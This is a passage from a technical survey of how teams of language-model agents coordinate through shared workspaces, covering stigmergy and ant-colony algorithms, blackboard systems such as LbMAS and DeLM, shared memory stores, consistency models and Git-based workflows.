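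The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined "stigmergy" in 1959, after watching termites rebuild damaged nests. The term combines the Greek words *stigma* (mark or sting) and *ergon* (work). The workers first drop soil pellets more or less anywhere. Once enough pellets collect in one place, the heap prompts passing termites to add more, and it grows into a pillar. When two pillars stand close together, the termites build them toward each other until they form an arch. No termite needs a plan of the nest or instructions from another termite, because the state of the building determines what each one does next.

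Here the trace is the work itself. Ants that lay a scent trail to food leave a different type of trace, a chemical called a pheromone that serves only as a signal. Some traces may be both work and signal. Biologists still debate how much termites respond to the scent of fresh pellets and how much to the shape of the structure.

Programmers leave both types too. A half-finished function is a piece of the work, and a comment that reads "Ana is fixing this" is a signal. Others can see the function's actual state by reading it, but they may struggle to tell what it is for. That is roughly what went wrong when Mediratta and colleagues' agents overwrote their predecessors' edits. A comment can explain the purpose, but it becomes false if Ana goes home or an agent crashes, and others then keep away from a task that nobody is doing.

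### Pheromone trails that fade

Pheromones solve this problem by evaporating. Marco Dorigo and colleagues turned the principle into a family of search algorithms in the 1990s. In a simple version, with $\tau_i$ for the amount of pheromone on path $i$, each round changes it to

$$\tau_i \leftarrow (1-\rho)\,\tau_i + n_i\,\frac{Q}{L_i},$$

where $\rho$ is the fraction that evaporates, $n_i$ is the number of ants that took the path, $L_i$ is its length and $Q$ is a constant. The first term is what remains of the old trail and the second is the new deposit. Each ant then chooses path $i$ with probability $\tau_i / \sum_j \tau_j$. Real ants don't measure paths, but those on a shorter one return sooner, which builds up its trail faster in much the same way.

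Suppose 100 ants choose between two paths to the same food, of length 1 and length 2. Both paths start with 100 units of pheromone, $Q$ is 1, and half the pheromone evaporates in each round. In the first round, 50 ants take each path. The short path keeps 50 units and gains 50, so it stays at 100. The long path keeps 50 and gains 25, so it falls to 75. In the next round, about 57 ants choose the short path. The table continues the calculation using expected numbers of ants, and its last column gives the result without evaporation.

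| After round | Pheromone on short path | Pheromone on long path | Ants choosing short path next | The same, without evaporation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 100 | 75 | 57% | 55% |
| 2 | 107 | 59 | 65% | 58% |
| 3 | 118 | 47 | 71% | 61% |
| 4 | 130 | 38 | 78% | 63% |
| 5 | 143 | 30 | 83% | 65% |

The colony comes to prefer the shorter path even though no ant has compared the two. Evaporation halves the strength of each deposit every round, leaving an eighth after three rounds. This speeds up the colony's choice because the initial 100 units, which carried no information, soon disappear.

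Now suppose a fallen branch forces a detour after round 5, lengthening the short path to 4 and making the other path better. With evaporation, most ants have switched after six more rounds. Without it, the switch takes 25 rounds, and would take longer if the colony had used the old path for longer, because new deposits have to outweigh everything the ants laid down there.

In real colonies, a bad path can become almost permanent. Simon Goss and colleagues (1989) offered Argentine ants a bridge with a long branch and a short one, and the ants usually settled on the short one. When the researchers added the short branch half an hour after the long one, most ants stuck with the long one. These ants respond more than proportionally to a stronger trail, so the branch with the stronger trail attracts most of the ants, and their pheromone keeps it ahead. Faster evaporation would help because ants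 choose almost at random between faint trails, so some would try the new branch.

Evaporation can also erase a trail that the colony may later need. If nothing blocks the short path in the example, after 25 rounds fewer than one ant in 1,000 takes the long one, and its trail has almost vanished. If a branch then fell across the short path, almost no ants would be on the long one. To prevent this, a later algorithm by Thomas Stützle and Holger Hoos sets a minimum amount of pheromone for every path, so that some ants always explore.

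Text in a shared file does not fade, which is why Lopopolo's team needed an agent to look for outdated documents. An engineer could instead give each note an expiry time that agents extend as long as the note is still true. How long a note should last depends on how quickly the facts change. A claim on a task should probably lapse within an hour if nobody renews it, but the reason for a design decision may hold for years.

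### Who decides what gets attention

Hearsay-II's scheduler had to compare every pending action in the system, and each new knowledge source added to its work. But this let it act immediately on a single important result. For example, when "are any" was joined to the rest of the sentence, the system immediately dropped dozens of rivals.

An ant compares only the trails in front of it, so a colony can grow without overloading a central manager. Ants favor trails with more pheromone, and the amount depends on how many ants have passed and how recently. One ant's discovery therefore has little effect until others repeat it, and its trail may fade before they do. The renamed billing function is a similar discovery, because only one copy posts the new name, once, but every copy that calls the function needs it. A scheduler could pass the name to those copies immediately if it identified the message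 as important. Under purely local rules, each copy would have to come across the note on its own before writing its next call.

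## Shared workspaces for language-model agents

Unlike Hearsay-II's knowledge sources, a language model can read any entry written in plain English and judge whether it has something to add. The copy that is writing the invoice feature could recognize a note about `balance_due` as relevant even if nobody had planned for such a note.

The model has to read the board to decide whether to act, so it uses tokens even when it does nothing. Designers have tried several ways of choosing which agents read what and which one acts next.

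### LbMAS: the whole board in every prompt

Han and Zhang's LbMAS, a system managed by a language model, answers exam-style questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. For each question, a model writes prompts for several expert agents in relevant fields. These experts join five permanent agents: a planner, a critic, a conflict-resolver, a cleaner that deletes useless messages and a decider that can declare the question answered.

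In each round, the manager reads the question, the board and a short description of each agent, then picks the agents that will act. Each chosen agent receives the entire board in its prompt and adds a message. The agents have no other memory. The process stops when the decider gives an answer or after four rounds. In a second version, all the agents then propose answers and the program picks the one most similar to the rest. The two versions had almost the same scores.

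LbMAS's shared board brought a small average gain. With each agent randomly assigned Llama 3.1 70B or Qwen 2.5 72B, LbMAS averaged 81.7% across six benchmarks, compared with 80.6% for the best rival team and 80.1% for Qwen alone, reasoning step by step. On MATH, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Qwen alone scored 76.4% and the mixed team 72.8%. When Han and Zhang ran every agent on the same model, the board raised Qwen's MATH score to 78.6% but lowered that of Llama, the weaker model, from 62.2% to 58.4%.

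LbMAS used 4.7 million tokens on the MATH problems, or about 9,400 per problem. Only one of its six rivals used fewer. However, the totals for three of the rivals include an initial search for a good arrangement of agents. One of these, AFlow, used 16.7 million tokens in total but only 2.1 million to answer the questions, so it would use fewer tokens than LbMAS given enough similar questions.

In the most informative experiment, Han and Zhang removed the manager and let every agent decide for itself whether to respond. Accuracy on three benchmarks changed by at most about half a percentage point, but the agents used 2.9 to 4.5 times as many tokens. Evidently they could do without a manager, but they contributed far more often than the problems required.

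Extra messages are expensive because later agents have to read them. If a board collects $N$ messages of $m$ tokens each, and each author first reads everything already there, the authors together read

$$m\,(0 + 1 + \dots + (N-1)) = \frac{m\,N(N-1)}{2}$$

tokens. With messages of 300 tokens, that is 13,500 tokens for 10 messages and 57,000 for 20. The cleaner helps to keep the board short, and accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1.6 points when it only marked redundant messages instead of deleting them. But each deletion also makes the prompt cache useless from that point on.

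The chooser need not be a language model. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ARIADNE*, use a formula to choose the next step in writing programs for programming contests. Their board holds strategies, tests and notes on repairs. The system arranges its drafts in a tree, runs tests on them, and gives each draft $u$, derived from an earlier draft $v$, the score

$$\mathrm{UCB}(u) = \bar{X}(u) + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N(v)+1)}{N(u)}}.$$

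Here $\bar{X}(u)$ is the average test-based reward so far, $N$ counts visits and $C$ sets the weight on exploration. The second term is larger for rarely visited drafts, so the system still returns to them sometimes, much as a minimum level of pheromone keeps some ants on an unpopular path. On 13 problems from a 2025 regional contest, ARIADNE solved seven within five attempts, compared with five for the best rival. Test results give this scheduler a firmer basis for rating drafts than Hearsay-II had for rating single words.

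### Helpers that volunteer

*LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (Salemi, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) describes a blackboard on which helpers decide for themselves whether to answer a request. The system receives a question and a large collection of data files, with no indication of which ones matter, and has to produce a Python program that computes the answer.

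Before any question arrives, a model sorts the files into groups by name and gives each group to a file agent, which opens some or all of its files and notes their structure. Another agent searches the web. These helpers support a main agent, which works on the question in up to ten actions, such as running code or posting a request for data. Every helper reads the request and decides whether it can contribute. A file agent that responds lists the relevant files and explains how to load them. Helpers post their replies on a separate board that only the main agent reads, so one reply can't influence another. In one example, three of eight helpers responded and together identified every file the question required.

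Salemi and colleagues compared posting requests with a version in which the main agent picked helpers by name. Posting raised the average score on three benchmarks from 24.0% to 28.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 27.6% to 31.4% with Claude Opus 4. A simpler system, which retrieved the five files that best matched the question, scored 18.5% and 23.0%, respectively. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, posting helped most on the largest collection, 1,556 astronomy files, where the score rose from 8.5% to 18.0%.

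Each question cost about 1.8 times as much as with named helpers and 2.3 times as much as with simple retrieval. All three systems took between 132 and 145 seconds, because the volunteers worked in parallel.

Salemi and colleagues credit the gain to self-selection, which means the main agent doesn't need to know what each helper has read. This explanation is plausible, but posting a request also consults every helper, and they did not test a main agent that sent each request to all the helpers. Some of the gain may therefore come from asking more widely.

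The helpers could divide themselves up because each had read different files. Thirty copies with identical contexts would probably all volunteer or all decline. Nobody assigns the helpers, but a central agent still decides what to ask, chooses which replies to use and writes the program.

### DeLM: a task queue and a shared log

In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context*, Mao, Gu and colleagues (2026) removed the central agent as well. Their system, DeLM, puts two or four agents on one programming task. Each agent has its own folder, and all share a task queue and a log of findings.

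The first agent takes one part of the job and posts other parts for its peers. After that, any agent can add a task or claim an open one. As in Linda, only one agent can claim a given task. Each agent can hold only one unfinished task at a time. The queue shows who owns each task, and the software tracks whether that owner is still running. If the owner crashes, an agent that needs the missing result builds it in its own folder instead of waiting forever.

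The log accepts three types of entry. A FACT records a finding with the evidence for it, a FAIL records a defect or an approach that did not work, and a completion summary records the result of a finished task. Agents can attach files, which others can inspect or copy into their own folders. Nobody can edit an entry, so corrections go in new entries. When an agent checks the log, it receives only the entries added since its last check, though it can still look up older ones.

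No central reviewer approves the findings. Agents are told to publish a result as soon as it could help somebody, even before checking it further. Each agent then tests its own solution against the original task and deals with any open FAIL that affects it. At the end, every agent submits a complete solution, and the researchers score each one separately.

In one run, four agents were designing an optical device, and two of them independently began to tune the same five measurements. One noticed the other's claim without a manager's help, stopped its own search and returned to a different part of the design.

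Mao and colleagues tested DeLM on ten long tasks from each of two benchmarks, running each task three times. Terminal-Bench tasks require work on a live command line, and DeepSWE tasks require changes to large codebases. The single agents were GPT-6 Astra running in Codex and Claude Opus 5.5 running in Claude Code. "With subagents" means the main agent could start workers and collect their results. The table gives accuracy, average time and total cost per task.

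| Benchmark and model | One agent | One agent with subagents | DeLM, two agents | DeLM, four agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, GPT-6 Astra | 72%, 27 min, $9 | 72%, 20 min, $26 | 85%, 17 min, $14 | 82%, 13 min, $24 |
| Terminal-Bench, Claude Opus 5.5 | 82%, 131 min, $20 | 80%, 139 min, $31 | 93%, 65 min, $18 | 89%, 53 min, $30 |
| DeepSWE, GPT-6 Astra | 88%, 17 min, $9 | 90%, 16 min, $25 | 98%, 13 min, $17 | 90%, 12 min, $31 |
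| DeepSWE, Claude Opus 5.5 | 72%, 50 min, $12 | 50%, 57 min, $20 | 88%, 33 min, $12 | 91%, 32 min, $24 |

Two DeLM agents were faster and more accurate than one agent in all four comparisons. They cost about the same or slightly less with Claude Opus 5.5, but 50–80% more with GPT-6 Astra. The accuracy figures are rough because each benchmark had only ten tasks, and some figures varied by more than 10 points between runs. Mao and colleagues picked tasks on which Codex with GPT-6 Astra had been slow, which may exaggerate DeLM's speed advantage over Codex. But the advantage was larger with Claude Opus 5.5, whose times weren't used to choose the tasks.

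Four agents always finished sooner than two, but they were less accurate in three of the four comparisons. With four, each agent built less of its own solution and copied more from the others, so a defect in one part could end up in several submissions. The benefit of adding agents was clearer on two tasks with no natural stopping point, in which agents had two hours to rebuild an existing program. When that program was the document converter pandoc, one agent passed 30% of the hidden tests, two passed 38% and four passed 50%.

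Mao and colleagues tested which parts of DeLM mattered by removing one mechanism at a time from the two-agent version on Terminal-Bench. Each removal brought the pair back to roughly the speed of a single agent (0.82 to 1.09 times as fast). Hiding who was working on what slowed the agents most, because they claimed overlapping work and noticed only after both had worked on it. Replacing the log with direct messages also removed nearly all the speedup, because messages did not build up into a record that agents could revisit.

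Accuracy depended less on any single mechanism. Removing one lowered it by at most 3.3 points, whereas the full system was 12 to 13 points ahead of a single agent. The remaining mechanisms may have made up for the missing one, but the experiment explains DeLM's speed better than its accuracy.

The log stayed short, averaging under 15,000 tokens at the end of a task. Reading it made up 2–4% of the total cost with Claude Opus 5.5 and 8–18% with GPT-6 Astra. But going from two agents to four multiplied the reading cost by 3.2 to 3.6, because there were twice as many readers and the log was about twice as long. If every agent read every entry, a group of several hundred would spend a great deal on reading.

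A plain-English log also works poorly for some tasks. On a benchmark that requires exact counting across many short records, DeLM scored 53%. A system that stored the records as data and analyzed them with code scored 56%, and a combination of the two scored 64%.

### A forum for 45 bug hunters

Anthropic tested whether agents could find security flaws using a looser type of workspace, an online forum. It ran 45 Claude Mythos Preview agents, each on its own virtual machine, and gave them all the same prompt and a list of 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed each other's findings on the forum, and a separate arbiter agent decided which were valid and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents that each searched an assigned section of the code.

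The swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about ten per million, while the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about three per million. The forum may not explain the difference, because the two groups searched different places. Anthropic had told the independent agents to look in each project's core directories, while the swarm could go anywhere and made about half of its finds outside them. The code there may have contained more flaws that were easy to find.

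Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per finding when counting only flaws in the core directories. The swarm still found more flaws per million tokens in the rounded figures, about five compared with three, but a count of 21 is too small to support a firm conclusion from this difference.

The forum's contribution is easier to see in how the agents worked. They specialized, built their own tools, and could move to wherever they expected to find the most flaws. The swarm and the independent agents found only 12 flaws in common, and the swarm missed nine that the independent agents found, so a team with enough money might use both methods. Anthropic did not report on a group that could search anywhere but had no forum, so it is hard to separate the benefit of communication from that of free movement. The choice of model also mattered a great deal, since a swarm running Opus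 4.8 with the same forum found only 41 flaws.

A group searching for flaws can also tolerate mistakes by individual agents, because an agent that misses a flaw does not break the others' work. Mistakes matter more when agents write parts of a program that have to call each other, because an error in one part can break another.

### McEntire's contrary result

The single agent did better in an experiment on a program of this type. *The Organizational Physics of Multi-Agent AI* (McEntire, 2026) compared four ways of organizing agents, including a stigmergic group that could coordinate only through shared files and other products of its work. McEntire told CIO that this group "failed to coordinate, which is the whole point of stigmergy" (*True multi-agent collaboration doesn't work*, 2026).

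McEntire describes the design in Pulse 2.0's *Interview With Jeremy McEntire About The Organizational Physics Of Multi-Agent AI*. Four arrangements each had to build the same backend, the part of an application that runs on servers, as seven separate services. All four used the same model, had a $50 budget and were scored under a scheme that McEntire had registered in advance. The arrangements were a single agent, a coordinator that could delegate to workers, the stigmergic group of eight agents working at the same time, and a pipeline that passed the work through successive stages of planning, coding and review.

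The single agent scored 28 out of 28. *Agentic AI Swarms Degrade Decision-Making* (Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology News) reports scores of 64% for the coordinator with workers, 32% for the stigmergic group and 0% for the pipeline, which spent $1.90 on planning and never wrote any of the program.

The sample is probably much smaller than these percentages suggest. Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology News refers to 28 programming tasks, and CIO to 28 attempts. But McEntire describes one task and one scoring scheme, and the percentages match scores of 18 and 9 out of 28. Most likely, each arrangement built the backend once and was scored out of 28. In the interview, McEntire does not name the model or mention repeated runs. One build per arrangement would be weak evidence for a general rule about teams, though it can still illustrate how a team fails.

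The stigmergic group produced incompatible interfaces at every boundary between services, which resembles the renamed billing function on a larger scale. Termites can coordinate through a pillar because it is already standing when they arrive, but agents that all start at once have no finished services to react to, so each may have to guess how the other services will work. DeLM's agents reduce this problem by describing shared interfaces in the task queue and publishing unfinished parts early. In one of Mao and colleagues' tasks, an agent shared a program for matching customer records before tuning it, so that a second agent could build the next step on real output.

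McEntire argues that coordination overhead depends on the number of communication links and not on the model's ability. In McEntire's analysis, overhead rises from 25.5% with 3 agents to 69.4% with 15 when every agent communicates with every other. Fifteen agents form 105 pairs but need only 15 connections to a shared board. The board saves less than these counts suggest if all the agents read everything, because each message still has 14 readers. The model also seems to matter. On the same Terminal-Bench tasks, with two agents in the same arrangement, reading DeLM's log accounted for 9.2% of the total cost with GPT-6 Astra and 1.9% with Claude Opus 5.5.

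## Shared memory stores and how they are kept consistent

DeLM's agents could read their whole log because it stayed under 15,000 tokens. A store that serves many agents for months can hold far more text than fits in a context window, so each agent has to retrieve the few entries it needs.

Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a simple shared memory store, a folder of text files that several agents can use. A note in each agent's system prompt gives the folder's location and purpose, and agents read and edit the files with their ordinary tools. A store can hold up to 10,000 files. The service saves every change as a new version and records which session made it. Access can differ between stores. In an example from Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, agents can only read a company-wide store but can both read and edit a separate store for each user.

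To find a fact in a folder, an agent must open the right file. Other stores let agents search by meaning. One is MemClaw, a commercial service that Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues describe in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026).

### From one agent's note to another agent's context

Suppose the agent that renames the billing function saves a note: "The function that computes what a customer owes is now named `balance_due`." MemClaw attaches the writer's identity, the time and a scope, which sets whether one agent, a group or the whole customer account may read the note. The agent can also supply the fact in a structured form, with a subject (the function), a property (its name) and a value (`balance_due`). If the agent just writes "renamed the billing function", no later step can recover the new name.

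The service then indexes the note. It computes an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, so that notes with similar meanings have similar numbers. It also checks for duplicates and for older notes that the new one contradicts. Until indexing finishes, a search may return only the old name. If the service fails to detect the contradiction, both names stay in the store as current facts.

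Later, the invoice copy searches for "how to get the amount for an invoice". The service collects notes with similar embeddings, removes those that are outdated or off limits to this agent, adds information about their sources and returns up to 20 of the best matches. If the note about the rename ranks 21st, the invoice copy never receives it. A faulty permission check gives an agent notes it should not have.

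Finally, the harness inserts the results into the invoice copy's context. If it leaves out who wrote each note and when, the copy has little basis for choosing between conflicting notes.

Margalit and colleagues tested these steps on the live service, their own product, in May 2026. They used a single customer account and did not compare the product with any other system.

Agents in the writer's group found a new note within 30 seconds in 117 of 120 attempts, and the three misses probably occurred because similar notes ranked higher. When the researchers searched for eight other notes immediately after saving them, each one turned up on the first search. MemClaw achieves this by indexing a note before it confirms the write. A write typically took 1.8 seconds, but in a test with heavier traffic the slowest 1% took at least 19 seconds. The researchers also stored 50 chains of four notes, each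 citing the one before, and could trace every chain back to its first note with the writers correctly identified.

Access control was less reliable. In one test, searches returned notes the agent should not have received in 72 of 164 cases, although another test found no such leaks in 80 searches. An agent that knew a note's identifier could also open it directly, even if the note belonged to a group outside the agent's permissions, because the server had the agent's identity but checked only the customer account. The operators fixed this the next day, and 36 further attempts all failed.

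The most instructive problem was that MemClaw's duplicate filter can discard a correction and leave the wrong fact in the store. The researchers submitted 200 pairs of notes that gave different values for the same fact, and the filter rejected 206 of the 400 notes. "The function's name is `total_due`" and "The function's name is `balance_due`" are nearly the same text, so the filter can treat the second as a duplicate of the first. Some of the rejections were due to repetitive wording in the test itself, so the rate in ordinary use may be lower. In the 90 pairs where MemClaw accepted both notes, it always marked the older one as outdated, within about six seconds. Margalit and colleagues suggest checking for contradictions before duplicates whenever a note includes the structured form.

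### When two agents change the same data

One agent can also erase another's work even when the index has no faults. Suppose two agents open the same list of function names, each adds a line, and both save the whole list. The second save erases the first agent's line. In *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026), four agents wrote to one shared entry under a last-write-wins rule, and some work silently disappeared in all 20 trials.

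A *lock* prevents this in the same way as the Linda tuple for the billing program, because only one agent can hold it at a time and the others wait. Under *optimistic concurrency*, no agent waits, but each notes which version it read, and its write fails if the data has changed since. Anthropic's memory store offers this check to programs that edit files through its programming interface. A program sends a fingerprint of the text it read, and the service accepts the update only if the stored text still matches it. Otherwise, the program reads the new version and tries again.

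Checking one file at a time does not solve the renamed-function problem, because the invoice copy reads the function's name in one file and uses it in another. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure on a live cluster of servers. A faulty update had left three services running a bad version of their software. Agent A was to find and repair them, while agent B was to set up a trial copy of one of them, running the same version as the original. Agent A listed the services before the trial copy existed, and agent B read the version number before agent A had corrected it. Both agents reported success, but the trial copy was still running the bad version.

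If either agent had finished before the other started, the trial copy would have ended up with the good version. Database engineers call a result *serializable* if the agents could have produced it by working one after another in some order. To guarantee this, locks have to cover everything an agent reads as well as what it writes, and the agent has to hold them until its task is done. The optimistic method has to check everything the agent read and restart the whole task if any of it has changed.

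Databases can make transactions wait or restart because they usually take milliseconds. An agent works for minutes and often reads far more than it needs, so it blocks others for a long time or loses a lot of work when it restarts. Lyu and colleagues tested coordination methods on ten pairs of tasks designed to conflict, with ten trials of each pair. Without coordination, only 13% of trials ended correctly. With locks, the agents were only 1.04 times as fast as when working one after another, because an average of 0.81 times per trial, two agents each held something the other was waiting for and one had to start over. The optimistic method, which lets agents work without locks and restarts them if they conflict, was slower than working in sequence (0.93 times the speed) and used 1.83 times as many tokens. The makers of the coding tool Cursor also had trouble with locks.

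CoAgent, the researchers' own system, relies on the agents' ability to repair their work. It ranks the agents in advance, and when one changes something that a lower-ranked agent has already read, CoAgent sends the lower-ranked agent the new value. That agent decides whether the change matters and fixes only what depends on it. In the example of the trial copy, agent B corrected the version with a single command. Messages must go only from higher-ranked to lower-ranked agents, because two agents could otherwise keep undoing each other's assumptions. For example, if one agent must set $x$ to half of $y$ and the other must set $y$ to half of $x$, each update would trigger another one forever.

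CoAgent ran 1.4 times as fast as sequential work and used 1.15 times as many tokens. In five of the 100 trials, an agent received a message but misjudged whether it affected its task. Every tool must also come with a list of what it reads and changes and, where possible, a way to reverse its effects. An agent can't unsend an email, so it has to wait to send one until all higher-ranked agents have finished. These trials involved only two agents at a time, and a large group would generate many more messages for agents to judge.

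### How current a read has to be

Large services keep copies of their data on several servers, and a change takes time to reach them all. Under *strong consistency*, every read returns the latest value. Under *eventual consistency*, a read may return an old value, but the copies will all eventually match if the changes stop.

Terry's *Replicated Data Consistency Explained Through Baseball* (2013) illustrates the difference between strong and eventual consistency with a game in which the home team leads 5–2. The store keeps each team's runs in a separate entry. A strongly consistent read can return only 5–2. An eventually consistent read can combine any past value of one entry with any past value of the other, which gives 18 possible scores. One of them has the visitors leading 2–0, although the home team never trailed. In the same way, an agent might read a function's new name from one server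 and its old list of arguments from another, and write a call that would not have worked with any version of the program.

Some useful guarantees fall between these two. *Bounded staleness* limits how old the data can be, for example to five minutes. A *consistent prefix* may be old, but it is always a state that once existed, so a function's name and arguments would match. With *read my writes*, an agent always sees its own changes. Without this guarantee, an agent that posts a note and can't find it a moment later may post it again.

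Strong consistency requires servers to contact one another, and sometimes they can't. Suppose the connection between two servers fails. The renaming copy posts `balance_due` to the first server, which confirms the change. The invoice copy then requests the name from the second server, which has received no update and can't determine whether the name has changed. The second server can return `total_due`, which may be wrong, or wait for the connection to come back, which may never happen.

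Eric Brewer proposed the *CAP theorem*, named for consistency, availability and partition tolerance, in 2000. As Gilbert and Lynch explain in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem*, no service on a network that can lose messages can guarantee both strong consistency and an answer to every request. Very slow messages cause the same difficulty, because a server can't tell a late message from a lost one.

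Gilbert and Lynch point out that one system can make different choices for different data. For a team of agents, claims on tasks should probably be strongly consistent, since two agents that both claim a task will duplicate the work. A list of debugging tips can safely be an hour out of date. Servers in the same data center rarely lose contact with each other, and a strongly consistent read usually takes much less time than an agent takes to write its next step, so most teams can probably use strong consistency for all their important data.

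### Text that an agent has already read

Strong consistency only guarantees that a value is current when the agent reads it. An ordinary program can look up a value again each time it needs it, but a language model works from the text in its context, where the old value stays after somebody corrects the store. Harnesses normally append new text and leave earlier text unchanged, partly to preserve the prompt cache.

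In *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, Liu, Fang and Qian (2026) tested how agents deal with this. They gave agents 40 questions that required facts from several documents, and planted a false statement in the documents for each question. They restored the original text as soon as an agent had read the false statement. The agent could then answer correctly only if it did not rely on what it had read. Without false statements, all three models answered all 40 questions correctly.

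| Correct answers out of 40 | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| Alert that the file has changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| Agent must look at the exact changes before answering | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Harness corrects the context | 40 | 40 | 40 |

An alert helped mainly when it led the agent to reread the file. GLM 5.2 was right in 17 of the 18 cases where it reread the file, but in only 6 of the 22 where it didn't. Requiring agents to look at the exact changes worked better but used more tokens, 1.08 million for Claude Sonnet 5 compared with 590,000 without a warning.

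The most successful method, Concord, records the file and lines that each piece of text in the context came from. When a file changes, Concord corrects small differences directly in the agent's context; for larger changes, it removes the old text and tells the agent to reread the file. Concord used 503,000 tokens with Claude Sonnet 5. However, corrections in the middle of a context interfere with prompt caching, so the savings in money may be smaller than the savings in tokens.

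The perfect scores come from a narrow test in which Concord monitored the one tool that made all the changes. Concord also doesn't revise anything an agent has derived from the old text. It could replace `total_due` with `balance_due` in the invoice copy's printout of the billing file, but the copy's plan and any notes it had made would still contain the old name. Compaction makes old text harder to correct because it replaces printouts with a summary that Concord can't trace.

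### The cost of keeping every agent up to date

The simplest way to keep agents current is to send each agent the latest version of a shared document at every step. With $n$ agents, $S$ steps and a document of $D$ tokens, this takes $nSD$ tokens. For 100 agents, 50 steps and an 8,000-token document, the total is 40 million tokens.

Suppose the document has only five versions over those 50 steps. Sending each version once to every agent takes $100 \times 5 \times 8{,}000$ tokens, or 4 million. The total is lower if some agents skip versions they don't need. More generally, if a document changes $W$ times after its first version, each agent needs at most $1 + W$ copies of it, so the share of tokens saved is at least

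$$1 - \frac{1 + W}{S}.$$

With four changes in 50 steps, this is 90%, regardless of the number of agents. These figures count only newly sent text. A document that stays in an agent's context is also part of every later query, though it is usually billed at the lower price for cached text.

Computer processors have a similar problem, because each core keeps its own copies of the data it is using. Under a set of rules called MESI, a core must get exclusive access to data before changing it, and the other cores mark their copies as invalid. They fetch the new value only if they need it. *Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026) applies these rules to documents that agents share. A central service records which agents have a current copy. In the version Parakhin recommends, the service waits until a change is complete before it marks the other copies as invalid. An agent that doesn't use a document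 while it changes five times has to fetch it only once.

Parakhin tested the scheme in a simulation without language models. Four simulated agents shared three documents of 4,096 tokens each for 40 steps. At each step, each agent had a 75% chance of reading or changing one document chosen at random. Compared with sending all three documents to every agent at every step, the scheme saved 95.0% of the tokens when 5% of actions were changes, and 84.2% when half were. When 10% of actions were changes, the savings fell from 95.5% with two agents to 84.1% with 16, since more agents make more changes.

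The comparison makes the scheme look better than it is, because the baseline sends an agent three documents in every step, while an agent in this simulation uses one document in three quarters of the steps. If agents fetched a document each time they needed it, without tracking which copies were current, they would already save 75% of the tokens. Tracking raises the savings to 95%, which is still a large gain because it cuts the remaining token use to a fifth.

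The best version of the scheme also depends on how agents get their documents. Parakhin expects the scheme to suit agents that hold a reference to a document and open it with a tool when necessary. But in a simulation of such agents, the recommended version used 20 times as many tokens as a version that sent notices as soon as a change began.

The service cancels an agent's sole right to edit a document after 30 seconds by default, so that a crashed agent can't block the document forever. On overloaded cloud machines, some models responded so slowly that the service canceled valid changes while the agents were still writing them. A longer limit would prevent this, but the other agents would then wait longer after a crash.

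### What remains unspecified

Processor designers have exact rules for which values a read may return. Yu and colleagues argued in March 2026 that shared memory for agents had no equivalent. They divided the missing rules into those that would determine when and in what order other agents see changes, and those that would determine what an agent should do when the entries it retrieves disagree. They also found no standard for whether one agent may read or edit another's long-term memory, or whether the unit of access should be a document, a passage or a record.

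Researchers have since made progress on the first part. Khan's *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) sets out a formal model in which an agent generates its planned changes, then writes them all at once. The model covers cases where the shared data changes while an agent is still generating its response. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, calls this work the first formal hierarchy of consistency rules for such systems. Khan does not claim the model matches any particular product, and fitting existing systems to it takes considerable work.

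Disagreements between entries are harder to formalize because they depend on meaning. A post on the blog Computer Architecture Today, by two of the researchers behind the March paper, notes that processors share plain values, whereas agents share plans and summaries that may be speculative or wrong. The post suggests settling conflicts by methods such as ranking sources, comparing timestamps, seeking a consensus or asking a person when the stakes are high. Suppose one note tells agents to use `balance_due` everywhere, and an older note warns that a customer's export program still requires `total_due`. The notes appear to conflict, but both may be correct. A rule that always prefers the latest timestamp would discard the warning and break the customer's export.

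## Version control and issue trackers for fleets of coding agents

Programmers had to deal with outdated copies and conflicting changes long before they had agents. Hundreds of people can work on one program because they share a *version-control system* and an *issue tracker*. The version-control system stores every saved state of the project and combines changes that people make separately. The issue tracker lists tasks with their owners and status. Groups of coding agents mostly use the same tools. The usual version-control system is Git, which Linus Torvalds wrote in 2005 for the developers of the Linux operating system.

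### Private copies and a shared history

A *commit* is a saved snapshot of the whole project, with its author, the time, a short message and a link to the previous commit. Because a commit covers every file at once, an agent that starts from one gets information that may be out of date but is consistent. It can't end up with a function's new name and its old list of arguments, as it might when it reads entries one by one from a shared memory.

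A *branch* is a line of commits that grows separately from other branches. Most projects have a main branch for the accepted version, and programmers start a new branch for each piece of work. Each agent also needs its own folder, because two agents in one folder would overwrite each other's files and test each other's half-finished changes. An agent can *clone* the project, which copies the files and their history, or use a *worktree*, an extra folder that contains one branch and shares the stored history with other worktrees on the same machine. Either way, it can edit for hours without holding a lock or waiting for other agents.

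The agent publishes its work by *merging* its branch into the main one. Many projects first require a *pull request*, a proposal to merge that lists every changed line so that people or other agents can review the changes. Most projects also run their *automated tests* at this point. These are short programs that run part of the code and compare the result with the right answer. A test for the billing program might set up a customer who owes $30 and check that the function returns 30. Running such tests automatically on every proposed change is called *continuous integration*.

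Git can also show which commit last changed each line of a file. An agent that comes across an unfamiliar function can look up who changed it and when, and restore an earlier version if the change was bad. The history includes the reason for a change only if the author wrote it in the commit message, and agents that don't know the reason may overwrite the change, as Mediratta and colleagues found.

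### A clean merge that breaks the program

To merge two branches, Git compares both with the last commit they have in common. If only one branch changed a given stretch of lines, Git takes that change. If both changed it in different ways, Git reports a *merge conflict*, and a person or an agent has to decide what the lines should be. In the billing example from the first section, this procedure finds nothing to report:

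| Version | Billing file | Invoice file |
|---|---|---|
| Last common commit | defines `total_due` | does not exist |
| Renaming copy's branch | defines `balance_due` | does not exist |
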